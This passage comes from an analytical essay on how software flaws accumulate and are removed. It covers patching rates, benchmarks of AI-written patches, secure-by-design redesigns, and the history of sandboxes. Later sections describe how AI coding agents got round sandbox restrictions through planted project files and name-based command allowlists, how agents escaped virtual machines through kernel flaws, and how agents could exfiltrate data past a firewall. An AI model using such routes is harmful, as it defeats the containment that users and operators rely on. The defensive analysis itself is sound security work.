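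Alexopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that developers were introducing significantly fewer vulnerabilities over time. Vulnerability lifetimes were rising for Chromium and Linux, though they were stable or falling slightly for Firefox. Rising lifetimes could mean that people are taking longer to find flaws, or that they are using better tools to find older ones. However, fixed flaws were younger on average than the code as a whole, which suggests that old code does get cleaner, even while flaws in new code keep the total high.

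Patching also doesn't seem to remove the most dangerous flaws first. Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), examined fixes for more than 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects and found almost no correlation between a flaw's severity and its lifetime. Lifetime depended much more on the kind of flaw. The median was at least 230 days for SQL injection, where a program runs a user's input as database commands, and at least 781 days for buffer overflows, a kind of memory error.

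### Fixes that fail

A fix can also leave the flaw in place or add a new one. To measure how often this happens, Li and Paxson searched each project's history for later changes that referred to the same vulnerability. They set aside 242 cases in which developers had made all the changes within a day, and examined 50 of the remaining 440 by hand. The first fix was incomplete in 26 of the 50 and had broken something else in 17 (four cases were both). Scaling these results up to all the vulnerabilities gives rates of about 7% for incomplete fixes and 5% for harmful ones. Developers typically took six months to complete an incomplete fix. The real rates are probably higher, since the search missed any repair that didn't mention the original flaw.

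Neuhaus and Plattner had concluded, more optimistically, that most vulnerabilities need only one fix, though their counts don't show this directly. Developers made a single change for 83 of the 292 Mozilla vulnerabilities, 33 of the 66 in httpd and 1 of the 21 in Tomcat. But many of the repeat changes were harmless. Tomcat's developers usually made the same fix separately in each supported version, and Mozilla's developers withdrew and redid patches that failed internal tests, before they reached users. If Li and Paxson are roughly right, about nine in ten fixes worked the first time, so the two studies agree more than they first appear to.

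Bad fixes at this rate don't stop patching from working. Let g be the average number of flaws that a fix removes, after subtracting any it adds. A clean fix counts as 1. A fix that fails, or that replaces one flaw with another, counts as 0. One that fails and also adds a flaw counts as −1. The equation becomes

dN/dt = a − grN

and the stock settles at N = a/(gr). Even if every harmful fix in Li and Paxson's sample had created a new vulnerability, g would be about 0.88. In the earlier example, with 5 new flaws a month and a 2% monthly rate of discovery, the stock would settle at 284 instead of 250. Patching loses completely only if g falls to zero, when the average fix removes nothing.

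### Patches written by AI

AI-written patches could come closer to that point, because agents are good at stopping the particular failure they see. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents 213 memory flaws and similar bugs in C and C++ programs, each with an input that crashed the program. The best agent, Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of cases. 81.7% of its patches held against related inputs, but only 59.2% both held and left the program's normal behaviour intact. Raising the budget for each task from $5 to $25 lifted this to only 61.5%.

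The agents' most common failure was to put a check where the program crashed, which left the cause in place for other inputs to reach. This is enumerative patching on a very small scale. Some agents deleted the feature that crashed. But an average of 95.7% of patches caused no new memory errors on ordinary inputs, so the agents more often failed to remove a flaw than added one. The tasks were also harder than usual, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lay away from the crash. Human developers sometimes missed the cause too, and Shen and colleagues had to discard those tasks.

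A study by the password-manager company 1Password is more relevant to harnesses, since one of its six flaws was in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports on 6,080 patches by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8:

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw cleanly | 26.0% |
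| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Correct advice about the cause raised the share of clean fixes to 31%, and wrong advice cut it to 15%. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked a route to the dangerous operation but left the operation available. Some replaced an allowlist with a denylist.

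If developers accepted such patches unread, g would be at most 0.46, and the stock in the earlier example would settle at 542 or more. If nearly all the patches in the bottom row had both failed and added a flaw, g would be below zero, and patching would make the software worse. But 1Password deliberately chose flaws that needed complex fixes, and it acknowledges that its default settings and cost limits may have made the models perform worse. The patches were also first drafts, whereas Li and Paxson studied fixes that developers had accepted.

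Agents do even worse when they have to find the flaws themselves. In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) used AI to build 353 small programs, each with several planted flaws, and asked agents to find and fix them all. The best agent did so in 28.33% of its attempts. Fixing four flaws out of five counted as a failure, so the failure rate is not the share of fixes that were bad.

AI-written patches have been improving quickly. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested agents on 63 flaws from a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. An agent from 2025 correctly fixed 33 of them, and the best agents of early 2026 fixed about 45. But 20% to 40% of the patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong, which Team Atlanta discovered only by reading all 630 patches by hand.

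The real limit may be how many fixes people can check. The equation assumes that developers fix more flaws whenever people find more. If they can properly check only c fixes a month, the stock of flaws changes at the rate a − c and grows without limit whenever a is larger than c, however good the search becomes. Anthropic told 1Password that AI now produces patches faster than people can verify them, and it still wants experts to have the final say. Mozilla, with a large paid staff, could fix hundreds of flaws in a month, but smaller projects may not be able to. In Neuhaus and Plattner's data, the number of people fixing flaws in httpd, which depends on volunteers, hardly rose when there were more flaws to fix.

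## The view that whole classes of flaw must be designed out

A third view is that finding and fixing flaws, however fast, does not remove their source. If a design lets developers make the same mistake in every new feature, they will keep making it, and each fix removes only one instance. Changing the design can reduce the number of flaws they add. Kern (2024) argues this in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, drawing on a decade of work on Google's own software.

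Some programming operations are safe only if the developer follows a rule every time. Kern says that a large web application can use such an operation in hundreds of places, and that a mistake in one of them can compromise the whole application. If developers get each place right 99.5% of the time, an application with 500 of them has about an 8% chance of containing no mistakes. Experience is of limited help, because the rule often depends on code the developer has never read. In one of Kern's examples, a developer fixing a memory leak creates a security flaw by releasing memory that seems to be no longer needed but that another part of the program still uses.

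The effect on the introduction rate is easy to write down. Suppose that developers write a risky operation m times a month and get it wrong with probability p. Then

a = mp + a<sub>other</sub>

where a<sub>other</sub> is the number of new flaws of all other kinds. If m is 1,000, p is 0.3% and a<sub>other</sub> is 2, developers add 5 flaws a month, as in the earlier examples. Training, code review and scanning before release all lower p. Redesign lowers m, because developers no longer write the operation themselves. If m falls to zero, a falls to 2, even if the developers are no more careful than before.

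People still have to find the flaws already in the code. At a discovery rate of 2% a month, this class starts with 150 flaws. The table compares a redesign with the kind of improved search Holley is counting on, which here finds 20% of the flaws a month.

| Flaws of this class left | Now | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
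| Redesign only | 150 | 93 | 45 | 14 |
| Better search only | 150 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Both | 150 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For almost ten years in this example, better search does more than redesign, which counts in Holley's favour. But with search alone, developers still add three of these flaws a month, so somebody has to write and check three fixes a month for as long as the software lasts. If checking is the bottleneck, adding fewer flaws may be the only way to keep up.

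### SQL injection

SQL injection is possible when a program builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, because the database receives a single string and cannot tell the two apart. A parameterised query prevents this by sending them separately. The developer writes the command with a placeholder, and the database treats the visitor's text only as a value to put there. According to Google's handbook on secure and reliable systems, an application is safe from SQL injection if all its queries work this way.

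It is hard to make sure that all of them do. Kern (2024) points out in *Secure by Design at Google* that developers sometimes don't follow the advice to use such queries, and that reviewers of large projects miss some lapses. SQL injection was still third on the 2023 list of stubborn weaknesses from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of kinds of software flaw.

Google therefore changed the functions that its developers use to query its Spanner database so that they accept only a type called TrustedSqlString, not ordinary text. Developers can build a TrustedSqlString from text in the program itself or from trusted configuration files, but not from a visitor's input. Code that passes anything else to these functions doesn't compile. Kern reports that SQL injection is now "essentially a nonissue" in Google's internal code. The gain came from removing the unsafe option, since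 developers could already write safe queries before the change.

### Cross-site scripting

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a web page, where it runs with the access of whoever is viewing the page. The flaw arises when an application inserts outside text into a page without first escaping it, which means neutralising the characters that a browser would read as code. The correct escaping depends on where in the page the text will appear, and a developer often can't tell whether another part of the application has already done it.

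Google made its page templates work out where each piece of text will go and escape it automatically. As with database queries, the functions that write to a page accept only special types produced by approved code. Kern says that Google used to find tens of these flaws a year in each large application, such as Gmail. Ten years later, it was finding a low single-digit number a year across all the applications built on the new frameworks combined. Nobody had ever reported one in the web version of Google Photos.

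Some cross-site scripting happens entirely inside the browser, when a page's own script passes text to one of about 60 functions that can run it as code. Google proposed a browser feature, Trusted Types, to deal with this. Once a site turns it on, those functions reject plain text and accept only values from a "policy", a short piece of code that developers write to check or clean the text. A reviewer can then concentrate on the policy instead of checking every call to those functions in the application.

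Kotowicz (2021), in *Trusted Types*, reports that Google had turned the feature on in more than 130 services and had seen no scripting flaws of this kind in them since. Chrome had supported it for little more than a year by then, so the absence of flaws is weaker evidence than it may seem. Kotowicz also reviewed confirmed flaws that outside researchers had reported to Google and estimated that Trusted Types would have prevented at least 61% of them. The rest came from mistakes in the code that cleans HTML, from an older framework called AngularJS, and from old code that Google had exempted. The 61% estimate is probably a better guide to what another company could expect.

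### Seven years of jackson-databind

The maintainers of the Java library jackson-databind fixed instances of one flaw for years and then only partly changed the design. Programs use the library to turn JSON, a common text format for data, into Java objects. If a developer enables default typing, the incoming text can name the class of object to create. Creating objects of some classes triggers dangerous actions, so an outsider who can choose the class may be able to take over the server. *CVE-2017-7525 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes an early case in which an outsider could run code without logging in.

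The maintainers responded with a denylist of dangerous classes and added to it as reports came in. By 2020 it held about 90 classes from 30 to 40 other libraries, according to the project's own *Jackson Polymorphic Deserialization CVE Criteria*. Any Java library might contain another dangerous class. The lead maintainer, Tatu Saloranta, wrote in a proposal for a new design that the set of such classes was "unbounded" and that blocking them was "not effective in long term".

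Version 2.10 put that proposal into practice in September 2019. It let developers list the classes that incoming text may name and refuse the rest. stack.watch's *Jackson Databind* gives the number of CVEs published each year:

| Year | CVEs | Changes to the design or the counting |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 | Denylist only |
| 2019 | 21 | Version 2.10 offers an allowlist in September |
| 2020 | 26 | Maintainers start to limit which new classes count |
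| 2021 | 12 | Last planned denylist release in January |
| 2022 | 4 | Maintainers no longer accept CVEs for dangerous classes |
| 2023 | 2 | |
| 2024 | 0 | |
| 2025 | 0 | |
| 2026, to mid-November | 17 | Researchers find ways past the allowlist |

The number of CVEs rose after the allowlist arrived because the maintainers were still extending the denylist for people on version 2.9. Of the 24 CVEs from April 2020 to January 2021, 23 were about additional dangerous classes.

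The fall in CVEs after that is poor evidence that the allowlist worked. The maintainers had decided to stop accepting this kind of CVE, so researchers could have kept finding dangerous classes without affecting the count. Tomas Hoger of Red Hat also noticed that the maintainers were still adding to the denylist in version 2.10.3, so they weren't relying on the allowlist alone.

Then, in June 2026, the project published seven flaws that one researcher had found, and more followed. The descriptions of the year's 17 CVEs fall into four groups. Six let an outsider write to fields the developer meant to protect, four let an outsider use up the server's memory or processing time, four got past the checks on class names, and three made the server look up network addresses or file locations the outsider chose.

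Three of the four class-name flaws were in the checks behind the allowlist. One check approved an outer class, such as a list, without properly checking the classes named inside it. Foojay's *7 New Vulnerabilities in Jackson in One Day* (2026), which promotes a company that sells fixes for old versions, traces this mistake to the release that introduced the allowlist. It had been there for almost seven years, including the two years with no CVEs. The June fix was incomplete, and another CVE followed in October. The remaining class-name flaw affected developers who hadn't set up an allowlist. By default, the library still protected them with a fixed denylist of unsafe types, and one type was missing.

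The allowlist was still an improvement, because each fix repairs a single body of code that the maintainers could eventually get right. Fixes to the denylist removed one class at a time, and there were always more to remove.

The protected fields are a plainer example of the same mistake recurring. A developer can mark a field so that only privileged users may set it, but the library writes to fields by several routes, and each route needs its own check. In 2026 the maintainers added the missing check to four routes, over more than one round of releases. GitLab's list of Jackson advisories describes one of the four as a "patch gap", because the earlier advisories covered only other routes. If every route had used one shared function to make the check, the maintainers would have needed to get it right in only one place.

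### Android's new code

Android, Google's phone operating system, is the best-documented case of a redesign that left most of the old code in place. Much of Android is written in C and C++, languages in which developers must make sure that every use of memory is valid. In Rust, another language, the compiler rejects most code that could use memory invalidly.

Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android*, a post on Google's security blog, reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70% (Vander Stoep, 2025).

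Google achieved this mainly by changing the language of new code. By 2025 its developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to Android, after allowing for deletions, but most of the existing C++ remained. *A Practical Guide to Transitioning to Memory-Safe Languages* (2025), an article in the engineering magazine *ACM Queue*, claims more generally that shifting "just new code" to safe languages can greatly improve security without rewrites that take years.

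Safer new code allows patching to reduce the number of flaws that remain. People were already finding and fixing old flaws, but developers were adding new ones just as fast, so the total held steady. Once developers stop adding new flaws, the same patching reduces the total. The "redesign only" row of the table above shows this case.

Ordinary patching could account for most of the decline. A fall from 223 to 50 in five years is about 2.5% a month, not much more than the roughly 2% implied by Alexopoulos and colleagues' data. Patching probably doesn't account for all of it, since developers were still adding some C++ throughout. The figures also count the flaws that people found, so they track the number remaining in the code only if people searched about equally hard each year.

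Vander Stoep also compares the density of memory flaws in the two kinds of code. Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people have had much longer to search the older code. But even if Google has found only one in a hundred of the memory flaws in its Rust, the true density would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the figure for C and C++.

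### Firefox's frozen prototypes

A redesign can also be small. Firefox uses JavaScript for some of its own code as well as for web pages. JavaScript objects inherit properties from shared objects called prototypes, so anyone who can alter a prototype also affects the objects that inherit from it. Firefox runs web pages in restricted processes and keeps its most sensitive work in a privileged parent process. The sandbox escapes mentioned earlier worked by corrupting prototypes in that parent process.

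Freezing shared prototypes by default makes them impossible to alter, so developers no longer have to defend each use separately. Mozilla could instead have added a check to each piece of code that a researcher had exploited, but any other privileged code that relied on a shared prototype might have been exploited next, including code that nobody had written yet.

The logs of Mozilla's 2026 AI search record failed attempts at these escapes. That is better evidence than an absence of reports would be, since researchers might simply have lost interest. The AI was also a capable attacker, as it found several other ways out of the sandbox during the same search. But Mozilla doesn't say how many attempts the AI made, and another attacker might try something it did not.

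The frozen prototypes withstood a much better attacker than Mozilla had in mind when it froze them, whereas Jackson's allowlist failed in 2026. A likely reason is that freezing prevents any change to a prototype, while the allowlist still has to interpret a class name that the attacker supplies. Designers of agent harnesses face the same choice between a sandbox and a command filter.

### Is redesign too slow?

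Redesign can take a long time. Trusted Types reached Chrome and Edge in 2020, but according to specification.website it wasn't available in all the main browsers until February 2026. Facebook's early tests on its main application turned up a long tail of code that would need changing. Holley's point that Mozilla can't stop work to rewrite decades of C++ is also fair.

Android avoided that problem by starting with new code, and some old code is easier to convert than it looks. When Microsoft prepared its Visual Studio Code editor for Trusted Types, a scan of nearly a million lines found 108 places that broke the rules, and Kotowicz says developers could fix 75% of them trivially. Google's first few conversions were hard, but most of the fixes were in shared libraries, so it could then convert more than 100 services in parallel.

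Safer designs can also speed up later work. Vander Stoep reports that Android's developers have to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and that reviews take 25% less time. Developers choose which language to use for which job, so some of the difference may come from the jobs rather than from Rust.

Harness makers have an advantage over Mozilla here because their code is young and they replace it quickly. In the imaginary harness from earlier, developers replace 10% of the code each month. If all the replacement code were safe, half the old flaws would disappear within about seven months, even if nobody looked for them. Rapid change makes patching hard, but it would make redesign faster. This works only if developers also rewrite the parts that matter for security, and they may prefer to leave a working permission check alone.

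### Compatibility

Jackson's maintainers knew in 2019 that the denylist had failed, but they couldn't remove default typing because existing programs depended on it. Their versioning rules let them drop old functions only in version 3.0. Until then, programs could keep using the old method, and any gain in security would depend on developers choosing to adopt the new one, as Saloranta (2019) told users on the project's mailing list.

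Google got its results partly because it was in a much easier position than an open-source maintainer. It could change its database functions and, at the same time, the code that called them, and a small team of security engineers could maintain the safe libraries for many thousands of developers. An open-source maintainer has no such control over other people's programs.

However, software can stay compatible with old code without leaving the unsafe option open to everyone. Google applied its rules to all new code and explicitly exempted old code, which gave it a list of known risks to work through. A harness maker could similarly turn on a new restriction for every new project and give existing projects a visible exemption. Anthropic leaves Claude Code's sandbox off by default, which is closer to Jackson's approach because the sandbox protects only users who turn it on.

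### New flaws in the new design

The code that enforces a safer design can have flaws too. Firefox isolates some outside libraries with a system called RLBox, and Mozilla used AI to find a gap in the code that checks values leaving RLBox. The potential memory flaw in Android's Rust was in an image library. About 4% of Android's Rust is in blocks marked "unsafe", where developers can do things the compiler can't check, and an operating system needs some code of this kind.

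Supporters of redesign argue that it limits the risk to a small part of the program. Kern's *Safe Coding* (2025) describes confining risky operations to a few modules, having experts examine those closely, and letting the compiler check that the rest of the program uses them properly. Experts can feasibly read 4% of a program that closely, but usually not all of it.

A mistake in the shared part, however, affects everyone who depends on it. Jackson's allowlist check was a small, critical module of the kind experts should have examined, yet its main flaw lasted almost seven years. A second barrier helps in such cases. Google caught the Android flaw before release, and Android's standard memory allocator would have made it impossible to exploit anyway. Sandboxes often serve as that second barrier, and engineers have rebuilt those several times too.

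### Errors of logic

Removing one class of flaw leaves all the others. More than four fifths of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory errors, and Rust would not have prevented most of them. As memory errors become rarer, a growing share of the remaining flaws will be cases in which the program ran as written but its developers had written the wrong thing.

Some logic errors do form a class that a design can remove. If each developer of a web service has to write the check that a user is allowed to make a request, some will leave it out. Kern recommends putting the check in the framework, which applies a written policy to every request before the application's own code runs. Jackson's protected fields needed the same treatment. In a harness, the equivalent would be a single permission check that every tool call must pass, including calls to the built-in file tools and to outside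 connectors.

No framework can determine whether the policy is right, and prompt injection is even harder to design out. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database can receive commands and data separately, but a language model has no such separation. Until someone finds a reliable way to separate them, redesigning an agent can only limit what the model can do after it reads an outsider's text.

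## Did sandboxes become safer by patching or by rebuilding?

Redesigns often rely on a sandbox to limit the damage when something else goes wrong, so it matters whether engineers can build a secure one. They have mostly tried two approaches. A language-level sandbox runs untrusted code in the same process as the program it protects, where the two often share objects, and relies on checks in the language or its libraries. An operating-system or virtual-machine sandbox runs the untrusted code in its own process or simulated computer and enforces the limits from outside.

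### Why a shared process is hard to defend

Untrusted code that shares a process with trusted code can call the same libraries, so the sandbox must check every dangerous operation those libraries offer. Java took this approach in 1996 with the Security Manager, which controlled what applets (small Java programs that browsers downloaded and ran) could do. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), which proposed abandoning the Security Manager, says this was feasible at first because Java 1.0 had only eight core packages. As the libraries grew, Java's developers had to add hundreds of checks covering dozens of permissions and review every new feature in case it let code bypass them.

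The checks also had to consider which code was behind a request. An applet that couldn't open a file might get a trusted library to open it instead, so the Security Manager examined all the running code that had led to the request. Some permissions also let code combine several safe operations into something that should have needed a much stronger permission.

Shared objects cause similar trouble. If confined JavaScript gets a single object from outside, it may be able to follow links from that object to the rest of the host program. Firefox's frozen prototypes closed one such route, but a language-level sandbox has to close them all.

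A process sandbox has less to control. A process can use its own memory freely, but to open a file or use the network it must make a system call, a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A filter on system calls therefore covers every library the process uses, including those not yet written. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examines five sandbox products for AI agents. One of them uses Firecracker, a program that runs small virtual machines, and Firecracker's own filter lets it make only 55 kinds of system call. But a single call can run a lot of kernel code, and the paper points out that restricting which code an attacker can reach doesn't make that code any less buggy.

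### Java applets

Researchers at Princeton University found ways out of the applet sandbox within months of Java 1.0's release. Java's developers fixed those flaws, but people were still finding new ones 17 years later.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Java 1.0 appears, and researchers soon escape its sandbox |
| August 2012 | Attackers use an escape that Oracle, Java's owner, hasn't fixed. Oracle issues a fix, and a security company almost immediately reports an escape from the fixed version |
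| January 2013 | Attackers use another escape. Oracle fixes it and makes Java ask users before it runs unsigned applets |
| February 2013 | Oracle brings forward an update with 50 security fixes |
| March 2013 | Oracle issues another emergency fix for a flaw that attackers are already using |
| 2015 to 2017 | Chrome and then Firefox drop the kind of plugin that ran applets |
| 2018 | Oracle removes its applet plugin from Java 11 |
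| 2021 | Java 17 marks the Security Manager for removal |
| 2025 | Java 24 permanently disables it |
| 2026 | Java 26 removes the remaining applet code |

The last two steps removed features that had little or no remaining use. Java 26 dropped the applet interface because, according to OpenJDK's *JEP 504* (2024), neither current browsers nor recent versions of Java could run applets. The Security Manager outlasted applets because it could also restrict programs on servers. But Reinhold (2024), in *New candidate JEP*, wrote that people had rarely used it for that and that it took a lot of work to maintain.

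Besides the escapes, OpenJDK gave up on the Security Manager because it was slow and because developers found its permissions so hard to set that many granted all of them. OpenJDK also calculated that the Security Manager could do nothing about 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list. OpenJDK now recommends isolating the whole Java process from outside, with containers or virtual machines.

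In *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, Firmstone objected to JEP 411 on the grounds of least privilege, the principle that each piece of code should have only the access it needs. An outer boundary does lose some of this, because it treats the whole process as one unit and can't give one library less access than another.

### vm2

vm2 is a library for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Web services use it to run scripts that their customers have written. It tries to make sure that a script receives only wrapped or cleaned versions of objects from the host program, so an escape usually starts with an object that slipped through untouched.

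The CyberSec Guru's *Security Alert* lists one escape from the vm2 sandbox in 2022 and six in 2023. After the last of these, in July 2023, the maintainer, Patrik Simek, announced that the project would end. The project resumed in late 2025. In January 2026, heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reported a new, critical escape, for which an update was already available. But BeyondMachines' *Critical Sandbox Escape in vm2 Library Allows Remote Code Execution* warned that version 3.10.1 was still unsafe and that users needed 3.10.3.

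GitLab's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) and *CVE-2026-24781* (2026), both dated 5 May, record further escapes that the maintainers fixed in versions 3.10.5 and 3.11.0. The CyberSec Guru counts eleven distinct techniques in that year's wave of reports. In August, OSV's *GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj* (2026) recorded another escape, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

The CyberSec Guru's list includes no escapes from 2024 or 2025, when the project was mostly dormant. HackingPassion reports that one of the 2026 escapes got past the fix for a 2023 flaw, so at least that gap existed throughout those two years, even though a plot of discoveries would have been flat.

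One of the vm2 escapes in GitLab's records works only on Node.js 25. vm2 can therefore become unsafe when someone else changes JavaScript or Node.js. Even freezing vm2's own code wouldn't stop new flaws from appearing, because the maintainers would still have to keep up with new language features.

### Chrome's process sandbox

Google designed Chrome assuming that attackers would sometimes take over the code that interprets web pages. Since its launch in 2008, Chrome has run that code in separate processes, called renderers, with very limited access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who wants the user's files normally needs one flaw to take over a renderer and another to escape it. If attackers had a working flaw of the first kind 30% of the time and one of the second kind 10% of the time, they would have both 3% of the time, provided the two were independent.

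Google has also changed the structure several times since then. On Windows, renderers could originally call win32k, a part of the kernel that draws windows and handles input. Win32k had a long history of serious flaws. Google moved the work that needed it into other processes, and by 2016 had blocked renderers on newer versions of Windows from calling it at all. Those renderers could no longer directly exploit any flaw in win32k, including flaws Microsoft didn't yet know about.

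In 2018 Google turned on site isolation in desktop Chrome. This puts different websites in different renderer processes, so an attacker who takes over one process can't simply read the data of another site the user has open. The change reduces what an attacker can get without escaping the sandbox, though it doesn't make escaping harder.

V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, is a common source of memory flaws. Its sandbox, which Google added to its bug bounty in 2024, sits inside the renderer. It confines V8's data to one region of memory and replaces ordinary memory addresses with ones that can't point outside that region. Like vm2, the V8 sandbox shares a process with the code it protects, but restricting addresses is simpler than policing what every object can do. Developers can still make mistakes, because code outside the region has to treat anything it reads from inside as hostile.

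Google's rising bounties suggest that escapes from Chrome's sandbox have become harder to find. The top reward for an escape was $15,000 in 2014, $30,000 in 2019 and $250,000 in 2024. The terms also changed, and the highest reward requires researchers to demonstrate that they can take over a process outside the sandbox. Google may also have raised its rewards to compete with people who buy flaws for use in attacks. Still, it would have little reason to offer so much if escapes turned up as often as they do in vm2.

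The kernel remains exposed because renderers need to make some system calls. Google Project Zero (2025), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, described a flaw in an obscure option for sending messages between Linux processes. Chrome never used the option, but its sandbox let renderers use it, and an attacker in control of a renderer could have used the flaw to attack the kernel. The flaw affected Linux 6.9 and later, so Chrome, like vm2, had become less safe because of a change in someone else's code. The sandbox's filter allowed the operation by name without checking for this option, much as a command filter in a harness can approve a safe-looking command with a dangerous argument. Chrome's developers had an easier fix than vm2's. They blocked the option for all renderers, which also protects against any other flaw in it.

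### Virtual machines and the host's kernel

A virtual machine gives untrusted code its own kernel, so taking over that kernel isn't enough to control the host computer. MicroVMs are stripped-down virtual machines that start quickly enough to use for a single task, and they have become popular for AI agents. For example, the coding service Replit rebuilt its sandboxes on microVMs to isolate its users' projects more strongly (Abdulhussein, 2026, *Inside Replit’s New Sandbox Engine, Part 1*).

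Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured how much contact five products had with the host. They ran the same data-processing task in each and counted the different kinds of system call that reached the host's kernel. They also ran 28 checks of whether the code inside could see details of the host, such as its processor model.

| Product | Kind of sandbox | Kinds of system call to the host | Host details visible |
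|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | 1 |
| e2b | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 0 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 0 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel running as an ordinary program | 41 | 2 |
| daytona | Container, which shares the host's kernel | 62 | 10 |

The microVMs did best on both measures, but daytona runs its containers in a mode that turns off Docker's usual system-call filter, so a well-configured container might do better than daytona's. The counts are also incomplete. arrakis had the lowest system-call count, but by default it let programs inside use an interface for creating further virtual machines, which exposed a good deal of extra kernel code.

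A rebuilt sandbox still needs patches. When researchers disclosed a flaw privately, the makers of the underlying software usually had a fix ready by the time the flaw became public. Products built on that software took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt new versions. The self-hosted version of e2b came with a version of Firecracker that was 399 days old.

In August 2026 the web hosting company Vercel publicly tested its microVMs by offering researchers up to $50,000 per report, and $1 million in total, for ways to break out within two weeks (Vercel, 2026). Vercel Sandbox runs each customer's code in a Firecracker microVM, and the company assumes that an attacker already controls everything inside. Attackers need a flaw to get that far in Chrome, but an agent sandbox is meant to run whatever code it receives.

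In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo describes taking three days to find a way from a virtual machine into its host. The flaw was in the host Linux kernel's networking code, which processes data sent by the virtual machine. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Yibelo used it to read small pieces of the host's memory on Vercel's live service. He took complete control of the host on his own computers, which he had set up to match Vercel's. Vercel said that nobody in the challenge had shown they could read a customer's files or secrets. In November, iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reported a further demonstration.

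The microVM had worked as designed. Yibelo got past it because the guest's data still had to pass through the host's kernel, which is very large and changes constantly. The fix added the same missing check at five places in the networking code, and its author called it "a defence in depth measure", distinct from a fuller check on data as it enters the kernel. This is close to patching one flaw at a time, but in code that thousands of companies share and many experts examine.

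AI is likely to find more flaws of this kind. Yibelo's team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning engine. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents escaped conventional virtual machines through kernel flaws. In those tests, Firecracker offered some containment but still had weaknesses.

### Leaks through the network

Untrusted code can do harm without escaping the sandbox. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) points out that a program with unrestricted network access can send out anything it can read, even from a perfect virtual machine. Vercel therefore runs a firewall on the host, where code in the sandbox can't alter it. The firewall reads the name of the site a program tries to contact and checks it against the customer's list of approved sites.

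In October 2026 the security company AIR announced a way round the firewall. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that code in the sandbox could exploit how servers handle digital certificates to make an approved server contact an attacker's server and pass information to it. The firewall didn't block this because the sandbox never contacted the attacker's server directly. AIR knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. Its co-founder said Vercel had asked for time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the problem.

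An allowlist controls which sites the sandbox contacts but not what those sites do with its requests. A related limit, which Vercel acknowledges in its documentation, is that approving a domain doesn't determine which website on a shared server receives a request. Cutting off the network completely would prevent such leaks, but agents often need to download software or call an AI model.

A more practical redesign is to leave less in the sandbox to steal. Vercel can keep passwords and access keys on the host and add them only to requests for approved services, so the code inside never sees them. This protection depends on the component that handles the keys working correctly. Endor Labs' *Docker Sandboxes vulnerability lets malicious AI agent kits steal developers' API keys* describes a flaw in Docker's product that let an add-on, once a developer had approved it, send the developer's real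 keys to an attacker. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0.

### Files that programs outside the sandbox trust

Coding agents have a further weakness because they write files that other programs on the same computer use. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes seven ways round the restrictions on four agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most of them, the agent only wrote files that it had permission to write. A trusted program outside the sandbox then ran those files or followed instructions in them.

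| Weak point | Findings | Agents affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project files that a program outside runs or obeys | 4 | Cursor (3), Antigravity (1) | Cursor fixed its three; Google downgraded the other |
| A powerful background program that the agent could contact | 1 | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed |
| An allowlist that trusted a command by its name | 1 | Codex | Fixed |
| Sandbox rules that permitted anything not listed | 1 | Antigravity | Google downgraded it |

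Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but considered the flaws hard to exploit, since an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a project containing planted instructions. That does make an attack harder, but programmers often open other people's projects, and protecting them from planted instructions is one of the main reasons to sandbox an agent. Cohen and colleagues have an interest in making the problem look large, because they work for Pillar Security, which sells software to monitor this kind of activity. However, the fixes and advisories from other makers show that the flaws were real.

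Cursor's three flaws of the first kind had the same basic cause but involved different files: those that set up a project's Python environment, those where the version-control program Git keeps its data, and those that configure commands to run automatically at certain moments. The Git flaw got past rules based on where files were stored. Cursor could protect each newly reported kind of file, but the list would never be complete because programmers keep installing tools that read project files. Cohen and colleagues recommend putting those tools under the same restrictions as the agent where possible, and asking the user before an agent changes anything that will run automatically. A restricted tool could do little harm even if it acted on a malicious file that nobody had thought to protect.

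### A smaller surface

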